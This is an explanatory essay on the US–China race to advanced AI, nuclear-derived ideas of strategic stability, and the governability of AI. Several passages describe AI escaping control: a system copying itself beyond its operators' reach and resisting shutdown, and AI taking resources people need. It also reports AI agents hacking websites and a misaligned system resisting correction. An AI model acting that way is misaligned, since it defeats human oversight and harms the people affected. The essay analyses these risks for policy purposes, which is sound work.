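# Stability and Governability as Goals in the Race to Advanced AI

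## What is the race to advanced AI, and what aims do the racers state?

The race to advanced AI is the competition among technology companies, and between the United States and China, to build the most capable AI systems and gain economic and military power from them. Private firms build most of these systems. Governments influence the race through investment, energy policy and export controls on advanced chips.

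The most commonly named goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. A country would have AGI if its banks, laboratories and general staffs could hand all their desk work to software with no loss of quality. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform, while Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* notes that no definition is universally accepted. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field of thought, so that one system would outdo the best living chemist at chemistry and the best living general at planning a campaign. Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI of every kind, because he takes "artificial" to mean fake, according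 to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

A first-mover advantage is the extra benefit of reaching a technology before one's rivals. The first firm to sell a good AI assistant, for instance, may keep customers who find switching tiresome. A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger, a lead that lets its holder overpower all rivals and keep them from catching up. A state would have one if it could disable every other state's nuclear forces by cyberattack and its AI kept improving faster than theirs. Dominance, as a goal, is a lasting position from which one actor can impose terms on the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an example in his *Situational Awareness* essays, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. In his example, once it is clear that the United States will win, it offers China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China accepts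 a non-proliferation regime because it has no better option.

All of this assumes that the winner can direct what it has built. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot correct or stop it. An example would be a system that copied itself onto computers beyond its operators' reach and kept running after they tried to shut it down.

### Who is racing, and where they stand

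Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, place three American companies at the front of the race in 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta and Alibaba have also said they aim to build AGI or superintelligence, and the start-up Safe Superintelligence exists only to build superintelligence. Scott names Alibaba, DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance as Chinese competitors.

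There is no agreed figure for the United States' lead over China. Kahl and Mitre thought the best Chinese models were only months behind. CBS News reports that Trump, after his summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, told reporters the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". He gave no measure for it and was explaining why he would not share the technology. Recent incidents show more clearly what the systems can do. By November 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI tools that carry out tasks online by themselves) had hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories had reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Businesses are adopting agents despite these incidents. In a 2026 Deloitte survey, almost a quarter of firms already using AI reported at least moderate use of agents, and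 only one in five had a mature way of governing them.

Some observers doubt that the US and China were ever in a race. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, contends that the story of a US–China contest for global dominance began as a fiction, that its strong version circulates almost only in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between mainly American companies. The companies had reasons to promote the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recalls a technology executive's 2025 open message to the new president, "America Must Win the AI War", and describes how the industry made the same case in newspaper advertisements and white papers. Even if the story began as a fiction, governments have since acted on it. Amadori and colleagues also quote an account, based on background conversations with President Biden's top officials, that every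 move aimed to keep China from getting there first. The Bank of China has announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI and robotics.

### Five races

The race to advanced AI also consists of several races. Kahl and Mitre counted five. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, adopts their list and treats the five races as events in one pentathlon.

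| Race | What the racers compete for | The American position in 2025, according to Kahl and Mitre |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Building AGI first | A narrow and fragile lead |
| Military and intelligence use | Faster intelligence and decisions, autonomous systems | Slow procurement and late access to new models, against a Chinese state that can direct civilian technology to military use |
| Economic adoption | Higher productivity in factories, logistics, health care and finance | Strong in software, behind China in manufacturing and industrial robots |
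| Global market position | Supplying the chips, data centres and standards that other countries build on | Investment goes to wealthy partners; China offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems |
| Safety | Nothing worth having: each side saves time by cutting corners, and the aim is to avoid the race | Both sides feel the temptation |

Only the technology race has an obvious candidate for a finish line, the day somebody builds AGI, and even that line may be blurred. Scott expects AGI to arrive gradually, since each system builds on the one before. The space race, by contrast, had clear goals, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. Lawfare draws the same contrast and adds that in past arms races, weapons developed by one nation soon spread to others with the means to build them, and that digital technology is easier to copy than most weapons. If rivals can match the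 first AGI within months, building it first is little more than a milestone. It would be a finish line only if something stopped the others from following, and the main candidate is AI that speeds up AI research so much that the leader stays ahead permanently.

The other four races have no such point. An army or an economy can always adopt more AI. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said of the global market race that if 80 percent of the world uses American technology, "that's winning". But that share could fall the next year. The race to the bottom on safety ends when the parties stop cutting back on safety, or when one of them causes a disaster.

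Several analysts conclude that Washington is preparing for the wrong kind of race. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) calls the premise of a single finish line misleading, because the United States and China are not converging on the same path to AI leadership. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* recommends a strategy for a marathon of diffusion, the slow spread of AI through an economy, rather than a sprint to AGI. Jackson argues that even if there is a finish line, the benefits of crossing it would build up over years, along with costs from accidents and misuse, and what matters is the benefits minus the costs. His argument depends on rivals being able to keep competing after the first one crosses the line, which people who expect a decisive strategic advantage would deny.

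### What the governments say they want

American official documents often use the word "dominance". In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the title "Winning the AI Race". Its opening sentence states that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan lists over 90 policy actions under three headings: faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and the export of American technology to allies. In the preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, Trump sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan seeks dominance because, according to a passage of its introduction reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...".

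On that reasoning, dominance is a matter of size, standards and income across at least four of the five races, which is far less than the power to defeat every rival at will. Trump's own phrase comes closer to that power, since nobody can undo a lead that nobody can challenge. The plan contains both senses, and a reader in Beijing could reasonably assume the stronger one. Its list of actions also includes precautions that the slogans leave out, such as research on how to understand and control AI models, a system for evaluating them, and preparation for AI incidents.

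The administration held this position in 2026. The White House's June fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises that the United States "continues to dominate globally". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets the armed forces and intelligence agencies the aim of "technical overmatch against our adversaries and strategic competitors".

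Industry leaders first seriously challenged this aim in September, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and the heads of rival companies backed him. ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that Trump replied a day later that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would not come about, and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". After the summit with Xi later that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump treats caution as a threat to the country's lead, though one could argue that a country a year ahead has time to be cautious.

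At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that need careful management, and rejected "any form of globalist regulation". In early December he again told reporters that whoever wins this race wins, and called the microchip the world's most powerful weapon, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian-language report *Трамп назвал микрочип самой мощной техникой в мире* (2026).

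In its official statements, China presents AI development as a cooperative effort, with no winner. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, which opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) asked that AI serve "shared prosperity and common security" and called for open-source development and for AI that is "secure and controllable". He said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) that he also wants AI always under human control, a larger role for the United Nations, and an end to "overstretching" the concept of national security. He compared AI to a powerful horse that still needs a rider, according to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). China also offered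 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and joint application centres with regional bodies such as the African Union and ASEAN.

This was a speech to foreign guests, so it is weak evidence of what China's leaders intend. Its message also suits their interests. China is subject to chip export controls, so it has good reason to object to the overuse of national security, and Scott notes that open models such as DeepSeek's shape technical standards and reduce dependence on American technology. The training places and application centres are also part of the race for global market position. At home, a policy called "AI Plus" promotes the use of AI in industry, farming, health care and public services, which is the race for economic adoption. Under its stated programme, China therefore competes openly in two of the five races. The published accounts of the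 speech do not mention who should build AGI first.

### Three doctrines

The official aims reflect different beliefs about what advanced AI will do. Amadori and colleagues, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three doctrines. These differ on whether AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing order among states and, if it does, whether its makers will be able to control it.

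People who answer yes to both hold the dominance doctrine. They argue that AI systems will at some point be able to do most of the work of AI research, so progress will no longer depend on the pace of human researchers. A small lead would then grow, because the better system also improves faster. The leader would use its AI to develop defences that stop nuclear missiles, cyberattacks that cripple a rival's means of retaliation, and vast swarms of autonomous drones. It could then easily disarm its opponents, or merely threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes for good. Some adherents hope for a gentler version in which a coalition of democracies gets ahead and bargains from strength. Amadori and colleagues also worry that whoever controls the winning system, perhaps a handful of officials or executives, could use it to seize power at home.

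Adherents of the extinction doctrine also forecast rapid progress and very powerful AI, but they expect developers to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue its operators' goals. People could lose control suddenly, if a system escapes onto other hardware, or gradually, as armies and firms hand over decisions for fear of falling behind competitors who already have. Adherents expect an uncontrolled system to eventually take resources that people need to live, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more energy and computers.

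Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of experts' probabilities for such an outcome, ranging from 0% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to over 95% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk). The experts disagree widely, but they are not all estimating the probability of the same event. Amodei's 10 to 25% includes deliberate misuse by people and states. The 50% listed for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, comes from an interview in which he called himself "kind of 50-50" on whether he was optimistic. Elsewhere he has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20%.

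Those who answer no to the first question hold the replacement doctrine. They expect AI to take over some or most human work while states, markets and property continue to exist. They are the least unified of the three camps and disagree about whether mass unemployment will follow. They fear concentrated wealth, mass manipulation, and harmful decisions for which nobody can be held accountable. Most expect slower progress than the other two camps do.

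The doctrines matter for policy because people who hold different ones will misread each other. An official who sees AI as an ordinary strategic technology may regard a chip embargo as trade policy, while a counterpart who expects AI to give a decisive strategic advantage sees the same embargo as the first step toward conquest. Amadori and colleagues use their classification to argue that states should start to coordinate before the experts agree.

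The division into three doctrines sorts people only roughly, as its proponents concede, because many experts hedge. Amodei appears under all three headings, for his hope that democracies can turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage, for his estimate of catastrophe, and for an essay on a world of cured diseases and automated work. The doctrines also don't cover every outcome. Jackson expects a long run of damaging accidents, each far short of a national catastrophe, that together could offset much of what AI earns, and none of the three doctrines gives this much attention. They also leave out the possibility that AI might prove as powerful as the dominance doctrine holds, yet several states might possess it, keep it under control, and have no reason to strike or to rush. People who call for a stable and governable outcome mean a world of that kind.

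## What do "stable" and "governable" mean as goals?

An outcome of the AI race is stable if no party has reason to strike, panic or rush. It is governable if legitimate institutions can still steer, correct and stop the technology. The idea of stability comes from nuclear strategy, where specialists have worked on it since the 1950s. The idea of governability comes from political science and the study of technology, and it has no standard definition for AI.

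### The nuclear idea of stability

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work shaped the idea, recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that strategists took the word "stable" from elementary physics. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is in stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge. A ball on top of an upturned bowl is in unstable equilibrium, and strategists feared that the nuclear balance was like this. *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Schelling and Morton Halperin published in 1961, opens by explaining that modern strategic weapons may give an enormous advantage to whichever side starts a war. If both sides keep their bombers on a few open airfields, the side that attacks first can destroy the other's bombers on the ground. Both governments know this, so in a crisis either might attack because it is afraid to wait, even if it never wanted a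 war.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of notes on deterrence, expresses this temptation as a formula. D1 is the damage the Soviet Union suffers if the United States strikes first. D2 is the damage it suffers if it strikes first itself and the Americans retaliate with whatever they have left. The difference, D1 − D2, is the Soviet penalty for waiting. The American penalty, d1 − d2, works the same way, and the measure of instability is the product:

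(D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each country would lose 100 cities if the other struck first and 20 if it struck first itself. Each country's penalty for being struck first is 80 cities, and the product of the two penalties is 6,400. Both countries then move their weapons to submarines that nobody can find, so even the side that strikes first would lose 90 cities. Each penalty drops to 10 and the product to 100. War would be at least as destructive as before, but neither side would gain much by striking first.

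Those submarines give each country a secure second strike, the assured ability to retaliate after an attack. The United States developed this ability around 1960. It kept some bombers in the air at all times, gave up missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put new missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviets were protecting their forces too. When senators asked why he didn't prefer a vulnerable enemy, he answered that the Soviets would consider attacking only if they thought their own forces were exposed.

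The formula supports him, since the product is zero if either penalty is zero. But it measures the danger of war from mutual fear and leaves out the danger of war for gain. If only one country has nuclear weapons, both penalties are zero and the formula rates the situation as perfectly stable, although that country could attack whenever it liked.

### Narrow and wide senses

*Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) sets out three uses of "strategic stability" identified by Edward Warner, who represented the US Secretary of Defense at the New START arms talks. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). A wider use is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The widest use is political and describes a region or world in which states live in peace and harmony.

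Governments use "strategic stability" in different senses. American documents mostly use the narrow sense, which PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes as a baseline because it is close to a 1990 joint Soviet–American statement. Acton finds that Russian officials use the term far more loosely, to cover NATO's conventional forces as well. Much of the Chinese literature treats balance and symmetry as part of the concept and concludes that it can't describe relations with a stronger United States. Beijing could therefore interpret an American offer of "strategic stability" in AI as an offer of parity or as an empty phrase.

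Acton favours an even narrower definition than Warner's first. He calls the relationship between two states that deter each other stable if neither has, or thinks it has, a reason to use, move or enlarge its nuclear forces for fear that the other will use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He deliberately leaves out most causes of war. Some strategists want an enemy to fear a disarming strike because they think the fear will deter it from starting a conventional war. If "stability" meant everything that prevents war, these strategists and their critics could both claim to favour it, which would obscure the trade-off they disagree about.

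The definition also shows that crisis instability and arms-race instability are the same reaction at different speeds. The table gives Acton's timescales with some of his examples, and the last column extends them to AI by analogy.

| Time the response takes | What frightened nuclear states have planned or done | A counterpart in the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Strike first, as Soviet war plans of the 1960s assumed | Attack or sabotage a rival's AI project |
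| Hours to days | Raise the alert, as China did in October 1969 for fear of a Soviet attack | Hand defences to AI systems that nobody has fully tested |
| Months to years | Move existing weapons, as the Soviet Union did to Cuba in 1962 | Divert computing power from civilian to military work |
| Years | Build mobile missiles and submarines | Train larger models sooner, with fewer safety tests |

For AI, stability in the narrow sense means that no party has, or believes it has, reason to do any of these things out of fear of what a rival will be able to do with its AI. A nuclear state worries about losing its arsenal in a crisis, but a state in an AI race may also worry about falling behind for good. It feels that second worry even in peacetime, possibly years before any rival is ready to attack.

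Whether a relationship is stable depends on more than the weapons each side has. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, notes that American and Soviet experts generally equated crisis stability with "first strike stability", which depends on the technical properties of the two arsenals. Acton considers such stability necessary but insufficient, because leaders under pressure also act on bad advice and misread each other. CISSM adds that routine military preparations can undercut diplomacy meant to prevent a war.

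### The security dilemma

Even states that want only safety can end up in an arms race, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of its intentions, because many weapons can be used for both defence and attack. The neighbour arms as a precaution. The first state takes this as proof of hostile plans and arms further, and both end up poorer and less safe than when they began.

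Acton's account of the Cuban crisis shows such a reaction. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was content with a small long-range nuclear force until 1962, when he learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This appears to be part of why he sent missiles to Cuba, which brought the superpowers closer to war. In AI, a state that builds a huge data centre to protect its own networks from cyberattack similarly leaves its rivals unsure of its intentions, since the same computers can run attacks. The dilemma explains less if one side does want to dominate, because the other side's fear is then correct.

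### Conflict beneath a stable balance

In 1965, Glenn Snyder described a side effect of both sides having a secure second strike, now known as the stability-instability paradox. Neither state dares to start a nuclear war because the other would retaliate, and each knows that the other will try hard to keep small conflicts from growing into one. Small conflicts therefore look safer, and states start more of them. The superpowers never fought each other directly, but they backed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. A 2009 statistical study by Robert Rauchhaus found that when both states in a pair have nuclear weapons, war is much less likely but lower-level conflict is more likely.

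The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, warned that "too much stability could make the world safe for coercion and violence", but he doubted that arms control would ever work well enough to remove the danger of unintended escalation. A stable AI balance might have the same side effect, since two states confident of surviving each other's worst attack could feel free to steal models, disrupt power grids or manipulate elections. Schelling himself worked on both stability and coercion. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that while he was developing the theory of stability, he also sent President Kennedy a memo on using nuclear weapons to coerce the Soviets over Berlin.

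### Change and inequality in a stable world

A stable relationship can change a great deal, but at a pace that governments can predict and manage. *Strategic Stability in Europe* defines stability as "resistance to sudden change", so that a crisis is unlikely to turn peace quickly into war. AI could transform medicine and industry within such a relationship, and the leading country could even lose its lead, as long as nobody had cause to fear a sudden attack.

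Stability doesn't require equal power either. Schelling argued in 1958 that equality between two forces matters less than whether the balance between them is stable. Two equal forces are dangerous if each can destroy the other on the ground, and a small force that can survive an attack may be enough to deter a large one. American officials grew more afraid of a surprise attack between 1951 and 1953, despite their country's nuclear superiority. In a chapter of Colby and Gerson, Michael Gerson reports that the United States had 428 atomic weapons to the Soviet Union's 25 in 1951, and 1,169 to 120 in 1953. A country with a year's lead in AI could be just as nervous if a rival could quickly cripple its data centres.

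### What would make AI governable?

"Governability" has several meanings in recent work on AI. NATO, which lists it among its principles for military AI, uses it to mean that people can interact properly with a system, detect unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a set of tests for robots, also includes legality, recovery from faults and usable audit records. On this view, a robot that avoids harm by refusing most tasks may be safe but still hard to govern.

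In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026), governability means that a system flags errors before it acts on them. The paper compares three AI systems that decide whether to uphold a ruling or send it back. The system it proposes got two cases wrong and referred both to a human reviewer. The other two systems carried out five and six wrong decisions without warning.

All three definitions describe properties of a machine or of the set-up around it. A government could buy only machines that meet these definitions and still not know what a private laboratory will release next month, or be unable to stop the release.

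Political scientists also consider those who govern. In the 1970s, they used the term "governability" in debates about democracies that had taken on more tasks than they could handle. Kooiman, in *Interactive Governance and Governability*, later divided the concept into a system to be governed, a governing system, and the interactions between them. In a fishery, these would be the fish and the boats, the ministry that sets quotas, and the inspections and meetings that connect the two. Good officials can still fail if the fish swim into another country's waters. In a later chapter, Kooiman (2016) names diversity, complexity, rate of change and scale as major influences on governability. AI looks difficult on all four counts. Its uses are varied, its inner workings are hard to interpret, it changes within months, and its developers sell it worldwide.

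The problem gets harder with time, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). His dilemma of control is that early on, a technology is easy to change, but society knows too little about its harms to justify changing it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By the time cities understood smog, millions of people owned cars and had arranged their lives around them. Collingridge called this entrenchment. AI would be entrenched once hospitals, banks and armies could not work without it, because switching it off would then do serious harm.

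Collingridge also saw competition between firms or states as an obstacle. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought it reduces the number of options and dulls critical judgement, because competitors concentrate on perfecting one approach and stop looking for others. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and the largest AI data centres have most of these features. His remedy was to keep alternatives open and prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct.

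Critics have found the dilemma too simple. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) observe that Collingridge never says precisely when "early" ends and "late" begins. They also object that he imagines society controlling a technology from outside, although researchers and their funders make choices about its purpose from the start.

There are also historical exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that civil aviation and nuclear power have good safety records even though nobody could calculate their risks well in advance. Competent organisations ran fairly few facilities or standard designs, engineers built in several layers of protection, and almost everyone agreed that strict control was necessary. The article puts AI in a harder group of technologies, which are so loosely defined that a rule written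 for the named technology may miss the risk. The comparison with aviation probably holds better for training the most advanced models, which happens in a few large facilities, than for the millions of uses that follow. There is no general agreement on strict control of either.

These ideas suggest a working definition of governability as the lasting capacity of legitimate institutions to observe, steer, correct, slow or halt a technology. Observing addresses the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) includes in it the ability to detect shifts in investment, technical capabilities and labour markets. The other four actions address the second half, when institutions know what is wrong and must be able to act. The capacity must last because inspectors who understand this year's models may not understand next year's.

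"Legitimate" is the most disputed word in the definition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) requires that an authority over AI justify its decisions with reasons that the people bound by those decisions could accept, and that no agent hold unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. The paper scores institutions by degree, which suits governability better than a yes-or-no test, since real authorities will meet these conditions only in part.

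### How governability differs from alignment, regulation and control by one actor

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, whereas governability concerns what institutions can do about the system. The public cannot govern a perfectly aligned system that obeys a secretive company, while a system with somewhat faulty goals may be governable if inspectors catch the faults and the operators can retrain it. The two are connected because a capable enough system with the wrong goals might resist correction, even under a court order. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows the word "corrigibility" from alignment research, where it describes a system that cooperates with correction, and applies it to governance as well. An authority needs a technical means of shutting a system down and the power to make the owner use it.

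Regulation is a tool of governance, but a country can have plenty of it and still have little governability. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) warns that a supplier may comply with every rule while the public body using its system has no independent way to check how the system behaves. A ministry that can't evaluate a supplier's claims before signing the contract has already lost much of its ability to govern. Conversely, an agency with skilled staff, access to models and emergency powers may govern well with few detailed rules.

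Control by a single actor is also a weaker condition than governability. A chief executive or president who can switch off every copy of a model has it under control, but if no court, legislature or board can make them do it, the rest of society depends on their judgement.

### Resilience

Resilience is the capacity of a society and its technical systems to absorb a shock, keep working and adapt. The word originally described the strength of materials, and the ecologist C. S. Holling gave it a broader meaning in 1973. He distinguished a system's ability to return to a set state after a disturbance from its ability to absorb change and persist, perhaps in a different form. After a fire, a forest shows the first ability if it regrows the same mix of trees, and the second if hardier species take over but it still shelters animals and holds the soil. A plan that aims only to restore the old state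 may fail if a shock is so large that the old state cannot return.

Amir and Kant (2018), in *Sociotechnical Resilience*, apply the idea of resilience to systems in which people and machines depend on each other. They identify three components: informational relations, sociomaterial structures and anticipatory practices. They also emphasise the ability to change deliberately from one form to another after a shock. For example, a hospital that loses its AI scheduling system to a cyberattack needs staff who know whom to call, backups such as paper records and spare equipment, and earlier drills. It adapts if it then redesigns its work so that it no longer depends on one supplier.

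Resilience helps with both goals. A country that can withstand a first attack has less reason to attack out of fear, and a society that can manage for a month without an AI system can more easily order it switched off. Whether rivals could rely on resilience as a strategy is a separate question. Calling something resilient also doesn't imply approval, since organised crime and poverty can be very resilient.

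### Four test cases

Suppose one country has a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and its legislature can inspect the systems and halt them. The technology is then governable at home. But rivals may fear that they will soon be helpless, and their best time to strike is before the monopoly is complete. Rauchhaus found that war is more likely when only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons. This is a reason for concern, but the pattern does not always hold. During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union built its own bomb instead of attacking. Foreigners would also have no say over a technology that could rule their lives, so it would be governable only for the monopolist's own citizens.

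Two evenly matched rivals could also have AI that nobody can halt. Each has put AI in charge of its defences and spread the systems so widely that no attack could disable them. Neither gains by striking first, so the relationship is stable in the narrow sense. But neither government can correct its own systems, because the features that protect them from the enemy also stop their owner from intervening. Peace then depends on the systems continuing to behave as they did when people last understood them.

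An entrenched autocracy could be both stable and governable by a purely technical standard. Its ruler could watch every AI system, stop any of them within the hour, and use them to find dissidents before they organise, while no foreign power could gain by attacking. Only the word "legitimate" keeps this world from meeting the working definition. Including that word makes the definition less neutral, since Washington and Beijing would disagree about which governments qualify, but without it the definition would count efficient tyranny as a success. Such a regime might also become very hard to undo, a danger known as lock-in.

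In the last case, several states and companies are close to a decisive advantage, their systems are exposed to attack, and no institution can inspect or stop what they build. Instability and ungovernability then make each other worse. Developers who fear a rival spend less time testing and are less inclined to look for a safer design, so the technology becomes harder to correct. A government that cannot halt its own AI projects cannot credibly promise a rival that it will, which gives the rival more reason to strike or to rush.

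## Would winning the race bring security?

People who want their country to win the race mostly argue that winning would make it secure. They believe that advanced AI will give one country or coalition power over all the others, and that only the leader will be secure. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Dario Amodei, both from 2024, make this case in detail.

### The case for dominance

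Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power among states and to give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He thinks China could still win the race, and that the survival of the free world depends on the outcome. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first.

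Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of the technology with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei called the result he hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

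At its strongest, the case has four premises:

1. Whoever first controls sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Someone will build such AI, so a country that holds back only changes who gets it.
3. A rival's victory would be worse than one's own, because an authoritarian state could make its rule permanent at home and extend it abroad.
4. A lead can be won, held for long enough to matter, and used well.

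If all four are true, a country that holds back takes on great danger and gains nothing. Wanting to survive would be enough for a government to accept this reasoning, even if it had no desire for an empire.

Some supporters also see dominance as a route to stability, because a developer with a large lead has time to slow down. With a 12-month lead, for example, it could spend six months on safety tests and still finish first. The winner could then end the race for everyone else. Critics of the race want these same outcomes, so this version of the argument deserves the same scrutiny as the four premises.

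Amodei has since become more guarded. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thinks it imperative to keep the Chinese Communist Party from taking the lead, and he sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI. But he now adds that they should do this "carefully and within limits". He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body and sometimes attacks it. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might use AI to seize power, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies such as his own fourth. He remains sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. His call in September 2026 for developers to slow down is hard to reconcile with the entente strategy's advice to scale up quickly.

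### Would the winner gain a decisive advantage?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Progress must come in a sudden leap, because rivals who see a slow advance coming will build their own systems or interfere. The new AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because no one can dictate terms to a state that can still destroy their cities.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI can meet the nuclear condition. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not provide a perfect defence or a reliable "splendid first strike", an attack that destroys all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Such a strike is extremely complicated, and nobody can test it under real conditions. The defender can also deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect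 its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. So even a country with a far larger economy and far better conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

There is strong reason to doubt that even a very large lead in AI would be usable against a nuclear power, because a president who relied on AI to prevent retaliation would be risking whole cities on an untried plan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does describe how AI could help to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons could knock out the command systems that would order a retaliation. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would also discover a method that people have not thought of.

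Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe. If Chinese leaders think that an American laboratory is about to make their missiles useless, they may attack the laboratory and start a war, even if Fearon is right that this is technically impossible.

The condition of a sudden leap is also in doubt. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, changed armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this work to suggest that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, which have to be manufactured. If a technology spreads gradually, a country can stay competitive without being the first to invent it. This supports the doubts about a finish line raised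 in *The Myth of the AI Race*, because the date of the invention would matter less than the following decade of manufacturing, training and repair.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare levels of AI capability to rungs on a ladder. A system on rung 30 might defeat a rival on rung 15 but fail against one on rung 29. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a single rung from which a country could defeat everybody below, including a rival just one rung down. If the advantage depends instead on the size of the gap, a country that reached AGI a few months early would have gained little.

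A large gap might open if AI systems began to improve themselves, as the dominance doctrine expects. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) call self-improvement a potential route to a durable lead, but they doubt it would produce one. Returns usually diminish as a technology matures, and so far each equal gain in AI performance has required multiplying the resources used. Arbel and Tokson expect chips, industry and electricity to limit progress, and China may be better placed than the United States in some of these. Rivals would also catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves, unless self-improvement was explosive.

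Amodei expresses a similar doubt in a footnote to his 2024 essay. He says that AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. His entente therefore doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but without one it's harder to see how a temporary lead would become the lasting one he calls an "eternal 1991". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the possibility of an explosion, because software might keep improving even if returns on data and computing power shrink.

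### Will someone build it anyway?

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, says some in the AI safety community consider superintelligence inevitable and would therefore prefer that their own group build it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* disputes the premise, arguing that people could still contest AI's present course, but a new "common sense" makes it look unavoidable and essential for American prosperity and dominance.

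Whether the race is inevitable depends partly on China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that governments were not yet in a real race to AGI. States were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between laboratories and countries, and many leading models were open-weight, so anyone could download and run them. They cite Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public rhetoric or known investments that it was taking part in such a race. Some of this evidence is now out of date. The US government has since told its armed forces and intelligence agencies to seek "technical overmatch", which looks more like a race between governments.

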